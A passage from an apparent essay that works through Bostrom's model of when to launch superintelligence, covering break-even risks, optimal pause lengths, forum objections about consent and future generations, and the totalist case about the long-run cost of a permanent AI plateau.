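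The case for the gamble depends on whether researchers can cure ageing without transformative AI, and the evidence that they can is weak. A forum commenter complains that Bostrom models this possibility but never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom replies that progress on longevity has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He adds that if people could become safe both individually and as a civilisation, the person-affecting view would favour developing AI much more slowly and cautiously.

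### Discounting and caution about one's own life

Bostrom then discounts later years at a rate *ρ*, on top of the chance of dying first. The break-even risk becomes

1 − *q*₀ × (*m*₁ + *ρ*) / (*q*₁ × (*m*₀ + *ρ*)).

At a discount rate of 3 percent, 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years are worth about 18. Discounting therefore lowers the break-even risk from 97 to 44 percent. If life after the launch is twice as good, the break-even risk is 72 percent.

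People may also value each extra year less when they already expect many. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately. If *x* is a person's discounted, quality-adjusted years, he gives it the value

*x*^(1 − *γ*) / (1 − *γ*),

with *γ* = 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. This *γ* applies to length of life, not to consumption as in Jones's model.

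| Assumptions | Break-even risk for launching now instead of never |
|---|---|
| No discounting, equal quality of life | 97% |
| 3% discounting | 44% |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good after launch | 72% |
| The same, with *γ* = 0.26 | 61% |

Bostrom reports the best launch dates rather than these limits, but the limits follow from his formulas and agree with his tables.

His value of *γ* implies less caution than many people probably have. Without discounting, someone with *γ* = 0.26 and 40 years left would refuse a coin flip between immediate death and 80 years of life, but accept one for a little over 100. If a person would take the coin flip only when winning made their remaining life ten times as long, their break-even risk in the last row would be 32 percent instead of 61 percent. Even 32 percent is far above the limits many people would set for a gamble with everyone's lives.

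### When waiting is worth the deaths

Society can also wait for a safer launch. Suppose a launch today has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone and safety research cuts this risk by a tenth each year. Waiting one year reduces the risk by 2 percentage points. But each person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year and losing an 80 percent chance of a very long life. This lowers their overall chance of a very long life by 2 percentage points, so the gain and the loss are almost equal.

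In Bostrom's model, people should wait until the risk has fallen to

*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *r* is the continuous rate at which research lowers the risk. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, *r* is about 0.105 and *p** is about 19 percent. At 50 percent a year, *p** is about 3 percent. Faster research justifies a lower limit because each year of waiting achieves more.

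The table gives a selection of Bostrom's best waiting times without discounting.

| Yearly cut in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
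| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

His table mistakenly gives 14.3 years instead of 31.4 for a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year. A commenter found the error by recalculating the figure.

The longest waits come when the risk is high and research makes slow progress. Very fast research soon makes the launch safe enough, and if research achieves nothing, people die during a wait that brings no benefit.

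Estimates of the risk differ enough to change the best launch date in the model. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, launching immediately is best at both the median (5 percent) and the mean (16.2 percent) from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer from the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* was between 40 and 60 percent, which would justify waiting about nine years. These answers are only a rough guide, because the question covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction and did not assume an immediate launch.

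Discounting makes the waits longer. With a discount rate of 3 percent and an initial risk of 50 percent, the best wait is 29 years if research cuts the risk by 1 percent a year, and 142 years if it cuts the risk by 0.1 percent a year. If research doesn't reduce the risk at all, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

For people alive today, waiting 142 years is the same as a permanent plateau, because without a cure for ageing they would all be dead by then. In the model, about 3 percent of them would survive, but only because it uses the same 2.5 percent annual chance of death for everyone, when real death rates rise with age. A permanent plateau is therefore best for existing people only if the launch is very dangerous and research can hardly make it safer, or if they have another way to live much longer.

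### Why the best pause comes late

Bostrom thinks safety research will progress fastest just after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI) but before they release it widely. Until then, researchers must work with weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on AGI. Once AGI exists, they can test the real system and use it to help with the research. Progress then slows as they finish the easiest problems.

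One of his scenarios starts on the day AGI becomes available. Research cuts the risk at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the next five years and 2 percent after that. A starting risk of 20 percent falls to about 14 percent after 3.6 months and 10 percent after 1.3 years, but only to 8 percent over the following five years. With 3 percent discounting and life twice as good after launch, the best time to launch is after 1.3 years, because many people would die during a longer wait and the risk would fall only slightly.

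The best pause in this scenario is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent or more. Bostrom also finds that it can be best to reach AGI sooner and then pause, a strategy he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If AGI would normally arrive in five years and a launch now would carry a 20 percent risk, the best choice in his model is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

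This is the weakest part of the case against stopping early. The rates of progress are assumptions, and the model leaves out any extra danger from rushing. A company that hurries to build AGI may make mistakes that it can't fix in a short pause, or provoke rivals into hurrying too. A late pause also requires developers to stop when the pressure to release their systems is greatest. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, because it ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimates current leads at a few months, so a pause of 1.3 years would require at least one rival to stop as well.

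Safety tests can help decide when to end the pause. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the new AGI is. The risk could be anything from 1 to 99 percent, with an average of 50 percent. Each time research cuts the risk by another fifth, developers run a test that the AI fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk.

In the scenario above, the best policy with testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk that the launch kills everyone from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In a similar scenario with faster progress in later years, testing shortens the pause, because people launch systems sooner if they repeatedly pass. The benefits are small because the tests are crude.

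A cure for ageing would justify a longer pause but not a permanent one. If the death rate without superintelligence fell to 0.07 percent as soon as AGI became available, the best pause at an initial risk of 50 percent would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to about 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5 percent. People would still want to launch superintelligence eventually, because Bostrom assumes that life afterwards would be twice as good. If AGI-level systems instead made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, the best pause would be shorter.

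Bostrom also warns that a pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help more. It could also cause a recession and make countries fight harder over what they have. A temporary ban could accidentally become permanent. Leaders are usually neither very old nor very sick, so they may prefer to wait another few decades, and their successors may then prefer the same.

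### Who gains and who loses

The old and the sick gain most from an early launch because they can't wait for a safer one, while the healthy young have the most reason to wait. Bostrom's rule for when to stop waiting uses the average death rate, but it can be applied to individuals by using their own. If research cuts the catastrophic risk by 10 percent a year, someone with a 10 percent yearly chance of dying should want to launch once the risk is below about 48 percent. For someone with the average death rate, the limit is 19 percent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so for now they lose nothing by waiting, unless the launch would also make life better.

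Poor and unhappy people also have more to gain, because their lives could improve more. With 3 percent discounting, the break-even risk is 72 percent for someone whose life would become twice as good and 94 percent if it would become ten times as good. People in poor countries also tend to die earlier, and the gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries can be more than 25 years. The gap in remaining years is smaller because poor countries have younger populations.

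Bostrom argues that prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, should favour an earlier launch. The argument works only if the worst off receive the benefits. One forum commenter suggests that perhaps only about 3,000 billionaires would live for 1,400 years. If a tenth of the population got the longer life and everyone else still had 40 years left, the break-even risk for average remaining life would be 77 percent. If only one person in a hundred got it, the figure would be 25 percent. For people who did not get the longer life, the break-even risk would be zero in both cases, because they would share the danger and gain nothing.

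The young would also have a stronger claim if life beyond about 70 added little value. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. On this view, a failed launch deprives the young of years that the old have already had. He rejects it because people today associate old age with illness, loneliness and dependence, which superintelligence might remove.

He cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over were willing to give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but little evidence of how much anyone would value their nine-hundredth year.

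### Children, parents and the survival of humanity

Jan Kulveit objects in the forum discussion that Bostrom's calculation leaves out much of what ordinary people want. They want their children to have happy lives, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom agrees that people have such wishes. He argues that concern for family roughly cancels out, because grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren while younger people might accept an earlier launch for their parents. He also thinks AI could help people understand the world better. But he leaves the wish for humanity to survive to a separate analysis, which he says he may never write.

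This omission matters more than the family question. Someone can believe that only existing people count and still give weight to what those people want, including that humanity survives after they die. Nothing cancels out that wish, because extinction would leave it unfulfilled for old and young alike.

Even a modest concern for later generations makes the best wait much longer. One commenter recalculated the waiting times on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. People could then expect to live another 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 to 6 percent. All the waiting times in Bostrom's table rise by at least four years.

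How much people care is less clear. Another commenter argues that falling birth rates and weak climate policy suggest people care far more about their living relatives than about the distant future. The commenter also cites research by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. But a person can care much more about their parents than about distant descendants and still give up 112 of 1,120 expected years to keep humanity alive.

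Another objection is that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. Under the simplest formula, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of success is at least 3 percent, which excludes the slimmest chances. But a 4 percent chance would have qualified, and if our ancestors had taken that gamble, we would probably not exist.

### Killing most people to extend a few lives

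Bostrom says in a footnote that *p* can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A commenter applies this reading to a different case. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97 percent of people, chosen at random, and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. The average life expectancy is the same as in a gamble with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, but most people would find the certain killing monstrous.

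The commenter adds that anyone who cares about future generations should think the gamble is even worse, because survivors of the certain killing could rebuild and have children, while a failed gamble would leave nobody to do so. Bostrom's formula treats the two cases as equally bad, and Jones's model would too.

Bostrom replies that the formula was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He suggests that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue. Some people also object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance, and the killing would leave a few people with enormously long lives and the rest dead.

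The two cases do differ in inequality. The distinction between killing and allowing progress is less convincing, because a developer who knowingly launches a system that will probably kill everyone is doing more than letting something happen. The comparison is a strong reason not to rely on average life expectancy alone, but it does not show that every risk is unacceptable, since people accept medicines and roads that will certainly kill a few of their users.

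### Consent and public attitudes

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He suspects that most people would reject a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse. In his view, overriding them on the basis of a model of their true interests would be paternalism.

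Haggstrom also worries that politicians and company leaders will treat the paper as a guide to policy, while Bostrom can still answer that he was only exploring one moral view. That worry is reasonable. Bostrom writes that his analysis supports no particular policy by itself, but he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating that this depends on the person-affecting view. Haggstrom's most alarming example, an immediate launch at a 95 percent risk, comes from the simplest models. In the version with 3 percent discounting, the best choice at that risk is to wait or never launch.

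Kulveit raises a similar objection, that the surgery analogy puts a social planner in charge and ignores the patient's wishes. Bostrom replies that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the options. People can likewise study the consequences of a launch without settling who should decide. He expects the actual decision process to be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he wants to know how people can improve it at the margin.

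This reply explains why the calculation is useful, but it does not answer the demand for consent. Unlike the patient in the analogy, people who would rather live out an ordinary life cannot refuse a launch that affects everyone.

Haggstrom gives no survey evidence for his guess about public opinion, and surveys that ask only how likely catastrophe is can't test it, because they don't measure how much risk people would accept. The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked only for a probability. Someone could answer 5 percent and consider that far too high, while someone else could answer 20 percent and still accept the risk. The survey of national security practitioners described earlier did ask how much risk they would accept, but in return for US leadership in AI rather than longer lives. A direct test would ask people what risk of extinction they would accept for a stated number of extra healthy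 years, with ordinary medical progress as the alternative.

A vote could produce a different result from Bostrom's average even if everyone considered only their own lifespan. The average depends partly on old and sick people, who gain most from an early launch. But about half the world's people are in their early thirties or younger, and most young people have time to wait. A majority might therefore choose a later and safer launch than the one that maximises average life expectancy.

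A few companies or governments may decide without asking anyone. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Better safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because they could lead these actors to launch a system they would otherwise have considered too risky.

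## The long-run opportunity cost of a plateau

Bostrom's calculation of when to launch superintelligence counts only people alive today. A totalist also counts everyone who might ever live, almost all of whom would live in the far future. A totalist therefore cares most about whether a plateau ever ends.

### How many lives could lie ahead

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gives three estimates of how many people could still live. The lowest assumes that humanity stays on Earth. If a billion people live there at any one time, the planet stays habitable for another billion years, and each life lasts 100 years, the total is

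10⁹ × 10⁹ / 100 = 10¹⁶ lives.

Bostrom estimates that if biological humans spread through the reachable universe, they could live at least 10³⁴ years in total, or about 10³² lives of 100 years each. If computers can run conscious minds modelled on human brains, the total rises to at least 10⁵² lives. He assumes that these lives are worth living, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life counts equally whenever it takes place.

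If a permanent plateau keeps humanity on Earth for the full billion years, and the best transformative future contains 10⁵² lives, the plateau has only 10⁻³⁶ of the value of that future. A totalist should then prefer almost any gamble on reaching that future to the plateau. Settling space without transformative AI would help little. A plateau would rule out minds modelled on human brains, because they could do essentially all human work, and the 10³² biological lives that would still be possible are only 10⁻²⁰ of 10⁵².

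The claim that a permanent plateau loses nearly everything depends on people settling space or computers being conscious. Otherwise the loss is far smaller, because there could be 10¹⁶ lives with or without the plateau. The comparison would then depend on how good those lives were and how long humanity survived.

The long-run opportunity cost also depends on whether the plateau stops more than AI. Bostrom uses "plateauing" for a future in which all progress levels off far below technological maturity. At maturity, productivity and control over nature are close to the highest possible. An AI plateau would lead to Bostrom's kind of plateau only if people can't reach maturity without transformative AI. Bostrom thinks rapid technological change makes plateauing seem less imminent, but he suggests that a stable global regime could cause it by blocking new technology. A very strict and durable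 ban on AI might become such a regime.

### What a delay costs

In absolute terms, even a short delay loses an enormous number of potential lives. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own and contains about 10¹³ stars. If the resources around each star could power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and running a human mind takes 10¹⁷, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ minds at once. Each century of delay would lose that many lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. With 10 billion biological humans around each star instead, the loss would still exceed 10 trillion lives a second.

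Bostrom nonetheless concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny share of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. If the usable future lasts *L* years, a delay of *D* years loses a share *D*/*L*. For a future of a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 percent, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of existential risk. Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of "over 10 million years."

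The philosopher Toby Ord reaches a similar figure from the expansion of the universe. Because the expansion is speeding up, distant galaxies keep moving out of reach, even for a signal travelling at the speed of light. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), Ord calculates that humanity could still affect about 20 billion galaxies and that about three of them move out of reach each year, or roughly one part in 5 billion.

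Waiting a million years would put only about 0.02 percent of these galaxies out of reach. The loss would rise to about 2 percent after 100 million years, roughly 20 percent after a billion, and roughly 80 percent after 10 billion.

A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it improves humanity's chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. Faster spacecraft would matter more than an early start, because ships limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as ships travelling near light speed. These figures assume that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts.

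### How long a wait can be worth

Bostrom's figure of 10 million years applies only if waiting is safe. During a real plateau, a war, a pandemic or the misuse of existing AI could end humanity before it built better AI. A ban could also become impossible to lift.

Suppose that building transformative AI now carries a risk *p*₁ of existential catastrophe, and building it after a temporary plateau carries a lower risk *p*₂. Let *q* be the chance that the plateau ends with humanity intact and still able to proceed. Compared with a future of this size, life during the plateau adds almost nothing, so a totalist can simply compare the chances of reaching that future. Waiting is better if

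*q* × (1 − *p*₂) > 1 − *p*₁.

For a permanent plateau, *q* is zero. It fails this test however dangerous the alternative is, unless catastrophe is certain.

If waiting cuts the risk from 20 to 5 percent, it is worthwhile only if *q* exceeds 0.80/0.95, or about 84 percent. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, humanity's chance of surviving the wait stays above that level for about 170 years. The table shows the longest worthwhile wait for other values, starting from a 20 percent risk today.

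| Risk after the wait | *q* must exceed | At a 1% yearly hazard | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 94% | 6 years | 61 years | 610 years |
| 10% | 89% | 12 years | 120 years | 1,200 years |
| 5% | 84% | 17 years | 170 years | 1,700 years |
| 1% | 81% | 21 years | 210 years | 2,100 years |

If the plateau carries a 0.1 percent annual risk of catastrophe, cutting the risk from AI from 20 to 19 percent justifies a wait of only about 12 years. The dangers of the plateau matter far more than the galaxies lost during it, because humanity would lose only about one reachable galaxy in 30 million over 170 years.

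The longest worthwhile wait is shorter if the ban might never end. In the main example, a 10 percent chance that nobody can ever lift the ban reduces that wait from 170 years to about 66. If the chance is above 16 percent, no wait is worthwhile. This is a problem for anyone designing a ban, because the features that help it last, such as a powerful central authority or a deep taboo, may also make it hard to end.

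### When to stop waiting

The 170-year limit is the longest wait that is better than building transformative AI immediately, but the best wait is shorter. After *t* years at a constant hazard *h*, the chance of reaching the long future is

e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)),

where *p*(*t*) is the risk of building transformative AI at that time. Another year of safety research raises the chance that AI goes well, 1 − *p*, but humanity has to survive that year. Waiting should stop when the yearly percentage increase in 1 − *p* has fallen to the background hazard. For example, if the chance of success is 95 percent and the hazard is 0.1 percent, another year is worthwhile only if research adds at least 0.095 percentage points.

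If research lowers the risk at a steady continuous rate *r*, the best time to build comes when the risk has fallen to

*p** = *h* / (*h* + *r*).

Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent, research cuts it by a tenth each year, and the hazard is 0.1 percent a year. Humanity should then wait about 29 years, until the risk is just under 1 percent. Waiting raises its overall chance of reaching the long future from 80 to 96 percent.

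With the same starting risk and research speed, the optimal wait in Bostrom's model for people alive today is only 8 months. His formula is almost the same as the totalist's, but it uses an individual's 2.5 percent yearly chance of death instead of humanity's 0.1 percent hazard. This difference accounts for much of the practical disagreement between the two moral views.

Slow research can justify either a longer wait or none at all. If it cuts the risk by 1 percent a year, the best wait is about 79 years, which raises the overall chance of success only to 84 percent. If it cuts the risk by 0.1 percent a year, waiting is more dangerous than building immediately.

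The hazard may also rise during a plateau. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying AI by another year might help even if other dangerous technologies continue to advance, because AI is probably the most dangerous of them. A delay of hundreds or thousands of years probably would not help, because safety research would have diminishing returns while someone might invent another dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. A long plateau therefore works best if governments can slow those technologies too.

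### Stopping at a dangerous level

If the yearly hazard never falls, a permanent plateau eventually ends in catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner base their case for growth on this. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, so the total risk depends on how long humanity spends at each level.

Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage with a hazard of 0.5 percent a year. Its chance of surviving the stage is 61 percent if this takes 100 years and 78 percent if it takes 50. If humanity stays there forever, the chance falls towards zero. Going back to an earlier, safer stage would not help for long, because people would have to live through the same dangers again. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of returning to the world of 1924, which would mean repeating the nuclear standoffs of the past century.

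This model gives no reason to expect that later stages will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government that can give up consumption for safety. The hazard is proportional to

*A*^*α* × *x*^*β*,

where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. In their simulation, *α* is 1 and *β* is 2. If technology doubles and people spend the whole gain on safety, *A* doubles and *x* halves, so the hazard falls by half. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend a growing share on safety. The hazard first rises and then falls, a pattern that economists call a Kuznets curve.

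In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if risk aversion *γ* is above 1. The simulation uses a *γ* of 1.5, 2 percent growth and a current hazard of 0.1 percent a year. The hazard rises for about 25 years before falling, and humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ahead ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

The simulation gives little support for taking risks with AI. If transformative AI provided the ten-year jump and had no other effect on survival, a one-time risk above about 1.1 percent would outweigh the jump's benefit to humanity's chance of surviving.

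The argument also assumes that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if they don't, faster growth can make catastrophe certain. Suppose the hazard equals *A*/(1 + *t*)², because safety measures improve with time however fast technology advances. Humanity has some chance of surviving forever if *A* grows in proportion to (1 + *t*)^0.5, but catastrophe is certain if it grows in proportion to (1 + *t*)^1.5. Treaties and trustworthy institutions may be safety measures of this kind, since they take time to build and faster computers may not help much.

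Developing a technology can be more dangerous than having it. The danger of a takeover by misaligned AI comes largely from development, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that if all the risk comes from new development, stopping completely is the safest choice. A real plateau avoids the danger from development but leaves the yearly risk from existing technology.

Governments may also fail to spend their new wealth on safety. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the model, argues that countries, however rich, build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing technology reduces total risk only if such failures are severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. A race between rival countries to build superintelligence could be such a failure.

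### If the danger never ends

Most estimates of what a plateau would lose assume that humanity will survive to enjoy the long future. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that this assumption is the main weakness of the large estimates. Bostrom, for example, calculates that if 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. But Thorstad points out that humanity faces existential risk every century. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, it would need a risk below about two in a million in each century. Many people who worry about the long-term future put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent.

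If a region can support *C* lives a century and the risk stays at *r* in every century, the expected number of future lives is about

*C* × (1 − *r*) / *r*.

At a 20 percent risk, the whole future is worth only about as much as four more centuries. The table shows how much that risk reduces Bostrom's estimate for Earth and two estimates by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill.

| Where people live | Lives if no catastrophe occurs | 20% risk a century | 1% | 0.1% |
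|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹² |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10²¹ | 10²² |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |

If people fill each region immediately, this does little to strengthen the case for a permanent plateau, because in every column, keeping humanity on Earth still gives up nearly all the lives that the Milky Way could support. The table makes that assumption, as Thorstad acknowledges.

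Suppose that settling the galaxy takes 100,000 years. At a 20 percent risk each century, humanity's chance of lasting that long is about 10⁻⁹⁷, so settlement adds almost nothing to the expected number of lives. At a 1 percent risk, the chance is about one in 23,000, and the expected number of lives in the galaxy is still vastly larger than on Earth. If both paths carry the same risk, the galaxy's expected number falls below Earth's when the risk exceeds about 3.6 percent a century. A totalist who expects a higher risk than that to continue forever has little reason to regret losing the chance to settle the galaxy.

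One reply is that the risk may be high now but fall permanently later (the time of perils hypothesis). The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that even a modest chance of this keeps the expected number of future lives enormous. If humanity faces a 20 percent risk in each of the next five centuries and then has a 1 percent chance of becoming almost perfectly safe, the expected number on Earth alone is more than 3 × 10¹³, thousands of times the 4 × 10⁹ in Thorstad's table. Space settlement could make humanity safer because, as Ord notes, a disaster in one place need not destroy independent settlements elsewhere.

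This is a good reply to the claim that the future is small, but it doesn't show which path makes the danger fall. The loss from a permanent plateau is enormous if transformative AI reduces the danger, but a totalist might prefer the plateau if that is what reduces it. Suppose the plateau would be safe for a billion years, while transformative AI would leave people on Earth with a 20 percent risk each century. The plateau would then lead to 10¹⁶ expected lives, and transformative AI to only 4 × 10⁹. Transformative AI would again lead to more expected lives if people could fill the Solar System within about 3,700 years, because so many more people could live there.

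### Falling birth rates and slow settlement

Thorstad also doubts that people will fill the space available. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than 5 in 1965, and for decades the average in most rich countries has been too low to keep the population stable. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average settles at 1.66, so each generation is about 17 percent smaller than the last and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Newberry similarly points out in *How many lives does the future hold* that Bostrom's figures describe how many people could exist rather than how many to expect.

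High birth rates in some groups, or technology that makes raising children easier, might reverse population decline. Thorstad is sceptical of both, because birth rates are also falling quickly in the groups with the largest families, and washing machines and shorter working hours have not stopped birth rates from falling overall. Still, projections over many centuries are very uncertain, since a small lasting rise in the average birth rate could turn decline into growth.

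Falling birth rates reduce the value of a plateau at least as much as the value of the transformative path. On a plateau, humanity would depend on parents choosing to have more children. Transformative AI might make parenthood much easier or greatly extend life, and conscious computer minds could be copied without parents. Thorstad leaves such minds out of his population estimates because he thinks too many questions remain open about whether they are possible and what their lives would be worth. If they are possible, his argument makes a permanent plateau look worse by comparison.

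Space settlement may also be slower than its supporters expect. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, people spread through the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light. Thorstad thinks settlers would first develop each new planet and move on only when it became crowded. If they advanced five light years every thousand years, humanity would spread 20 times more slowly than in Tarsney's model and reach about 1/8,000 of the volume of space in the same time.

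Tarsney compares spending $1 million on global health with spending it to prevent extinction. At his original settlement speed, preventing extinction is the better choice if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3 percent a century. At Thorstad's slower speed, the risk has to be below about 0.15 percent. Slow settlement therefore matters most if the danger persists. If the danger ends, humanity eventually reaches most of the same places, and even an 8,000-fold reduction is small compared with the difference in scale between Earth and the Milky Way.

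The more basic doubt is whether anyone can settle other stars at all. Ord notes that spacecraft travelling between groups of galaxies would have to keep working for millions of years, survive high-speed collisions with dust, and slow down when they arrived. He thinks such journeys would be particularly hard for biological humans. These difficulties could make settlement unrealistic for anyone, or possible only for very advanced machines, in which case a plateau would rule it out.

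Settling the Solar System alone would be enough to make the loss very large. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that it could support a billion times as many people as Earth. A permanent plateau would have little effect on the number of future people only if large-scale settlement is impossible even within the Solar System, or if people could achieve it without transformative AI.

### Discounting the far future

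Even a low discount rate can make these enormous numbers irrelevant. At 1 percent a year, a benefit 8,300 years away has to be 10³⁶ times as large as a benefit today to count equally. Most of Bostrom's 10⁵² lives would occur much later than that. Discounting at 1 percent also shortens the longest worthwhile temporary plateau, from 170 years to about 16 in the example where waiting cuts the risk from 20 to 5 percent.

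In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord answers the usual reasons for discounting future benefits. If later generations are richer, an extra dollar will buy them less wellbeing, but that wellbeing will matter just as much. People may be impatient for their own pleasures, but Ord cites experiments in which they cared little about when other people benefited.

Uncertainty about survival is a better reason to discount future benefits, since they are worthless if nobody is alive to enjoy them. Ord prefers to estimate that danger directly, because it can change over time and people can reduce it. The condition for a worthwhile wait already accounts for it directly through *q*, so discounting for it as well would count it twice.

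Ord's case is persuasive for anyone who thinks that a person's wellbeing matters equally whenever they live. Someone can reject that principle and care more about people closer to the present, but a constant discount rate is a strange way to express this. A rate of 1 percent a year makes one life today worth about 22,000 lives a thousand years from now. Bostrom suggests in *Astronomical Waste* that his conclusion can hold with some discounting, but the rate would have to be extremely low or fall over time.

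### Tiny probabilities of vast value

If a permanent plateau has only 10⁻³⁶ of the value of success, the transformative path has the higher expected value even if it has a 99.9999 percent chance of killing everyone. Many people take this as evidence that the reasoning is flawed. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a tiny chance of an enormous good outweighs any ordinary benefit.

Thorstad mentions several ways to resist it, including ignoring very small probabilities and giving extra weight to bad outcomes or to uncertainty about the odds. But he thinks these objections are often too weak on their own when the numbers are astronomical. For example, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost only 14 cents for each expected life saved, and it is hard to argue that this is too much. He thinks such objections work better alongside more realistic estimates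 of the future.

Ignoring tiny probabilities only weakly supports a permanent plateau. It rules out a gamble with a one in a billion chance of success, but by most estimates transformative AI is far more likely to succeed. If AI has an 80 percent chance of going well and large-scale space settlement has a 10 percent chance of being possible, the chance of a vast future is 8 percent, which few people would ignore in any other decision.

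A limit on the future's value makes a larger difference. If the best possible future is worth at most twice as much as a permanent plateau, the break-even risk is at most 50 percent, and if the limit is ten times as much, it is at most 90 percent. Such limits rule out the most extreme gambles, but any particular limit is hard to justify, and all of them imply that additional happy lives eventually add almost no value.

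This problem affects the case for a temporary plateau much less. The condition *q* × (1 − *p*₂) > 1 − *p*₁ depends only on the probabilities of surviving the wait and of AI going well, not on astronomical numbers. If the future has limited value, life during the plateau also makes up a larger share of the total, which makes waiting more attractive. Distrusting figures like 10⁵² therefore weakens the case against a permanent plateau without weakening the case for a temporary one.

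## Whether a plateau counts as a good outcome

Researchers have classed a permanent plateau both as a way for humanity to survive AI and as a kind of existential catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues count technical and enforced plateaus as survival. Haggstrom's *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* also includes a technical obstacle among the ways to avoid an AI apocalypse. But Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk puts "plateauing" in the same general category as human extinction.

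Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne disagree with Bostrom because they ask whether humanity survives the next few thousand years with its freedom of choice intact, while he asks whether it ever realises its potential. If ten billion people live pleasantly on Earth for a million years but never develop any further, humanity has survived, but by Bostrom's definition it has also suffered an existential catastrophe.

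An outcome can count as survival and still be very bad. *AI Survival Stories* suggests that accidents could lead to a ban on AI, and that if AI killed half of humanity, the survivors would surely prohibit it forever. This would count as survival by plateau as long as the population recovered.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, distinguishes the goal of Safety, which is avoiding a loss of control over AI, from the goal of Benefits, which is getting access to the main gains from superintelligence. A plateau achieves Safety and gives up Benefits, so people will judge it very differently depending on which goal they mainly care about.

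### Bostrom's four classes and the "OK outcome" rule

Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes by whether humanity reaches technological maturity and what happens if it does:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a very bad form that nobody can put right.
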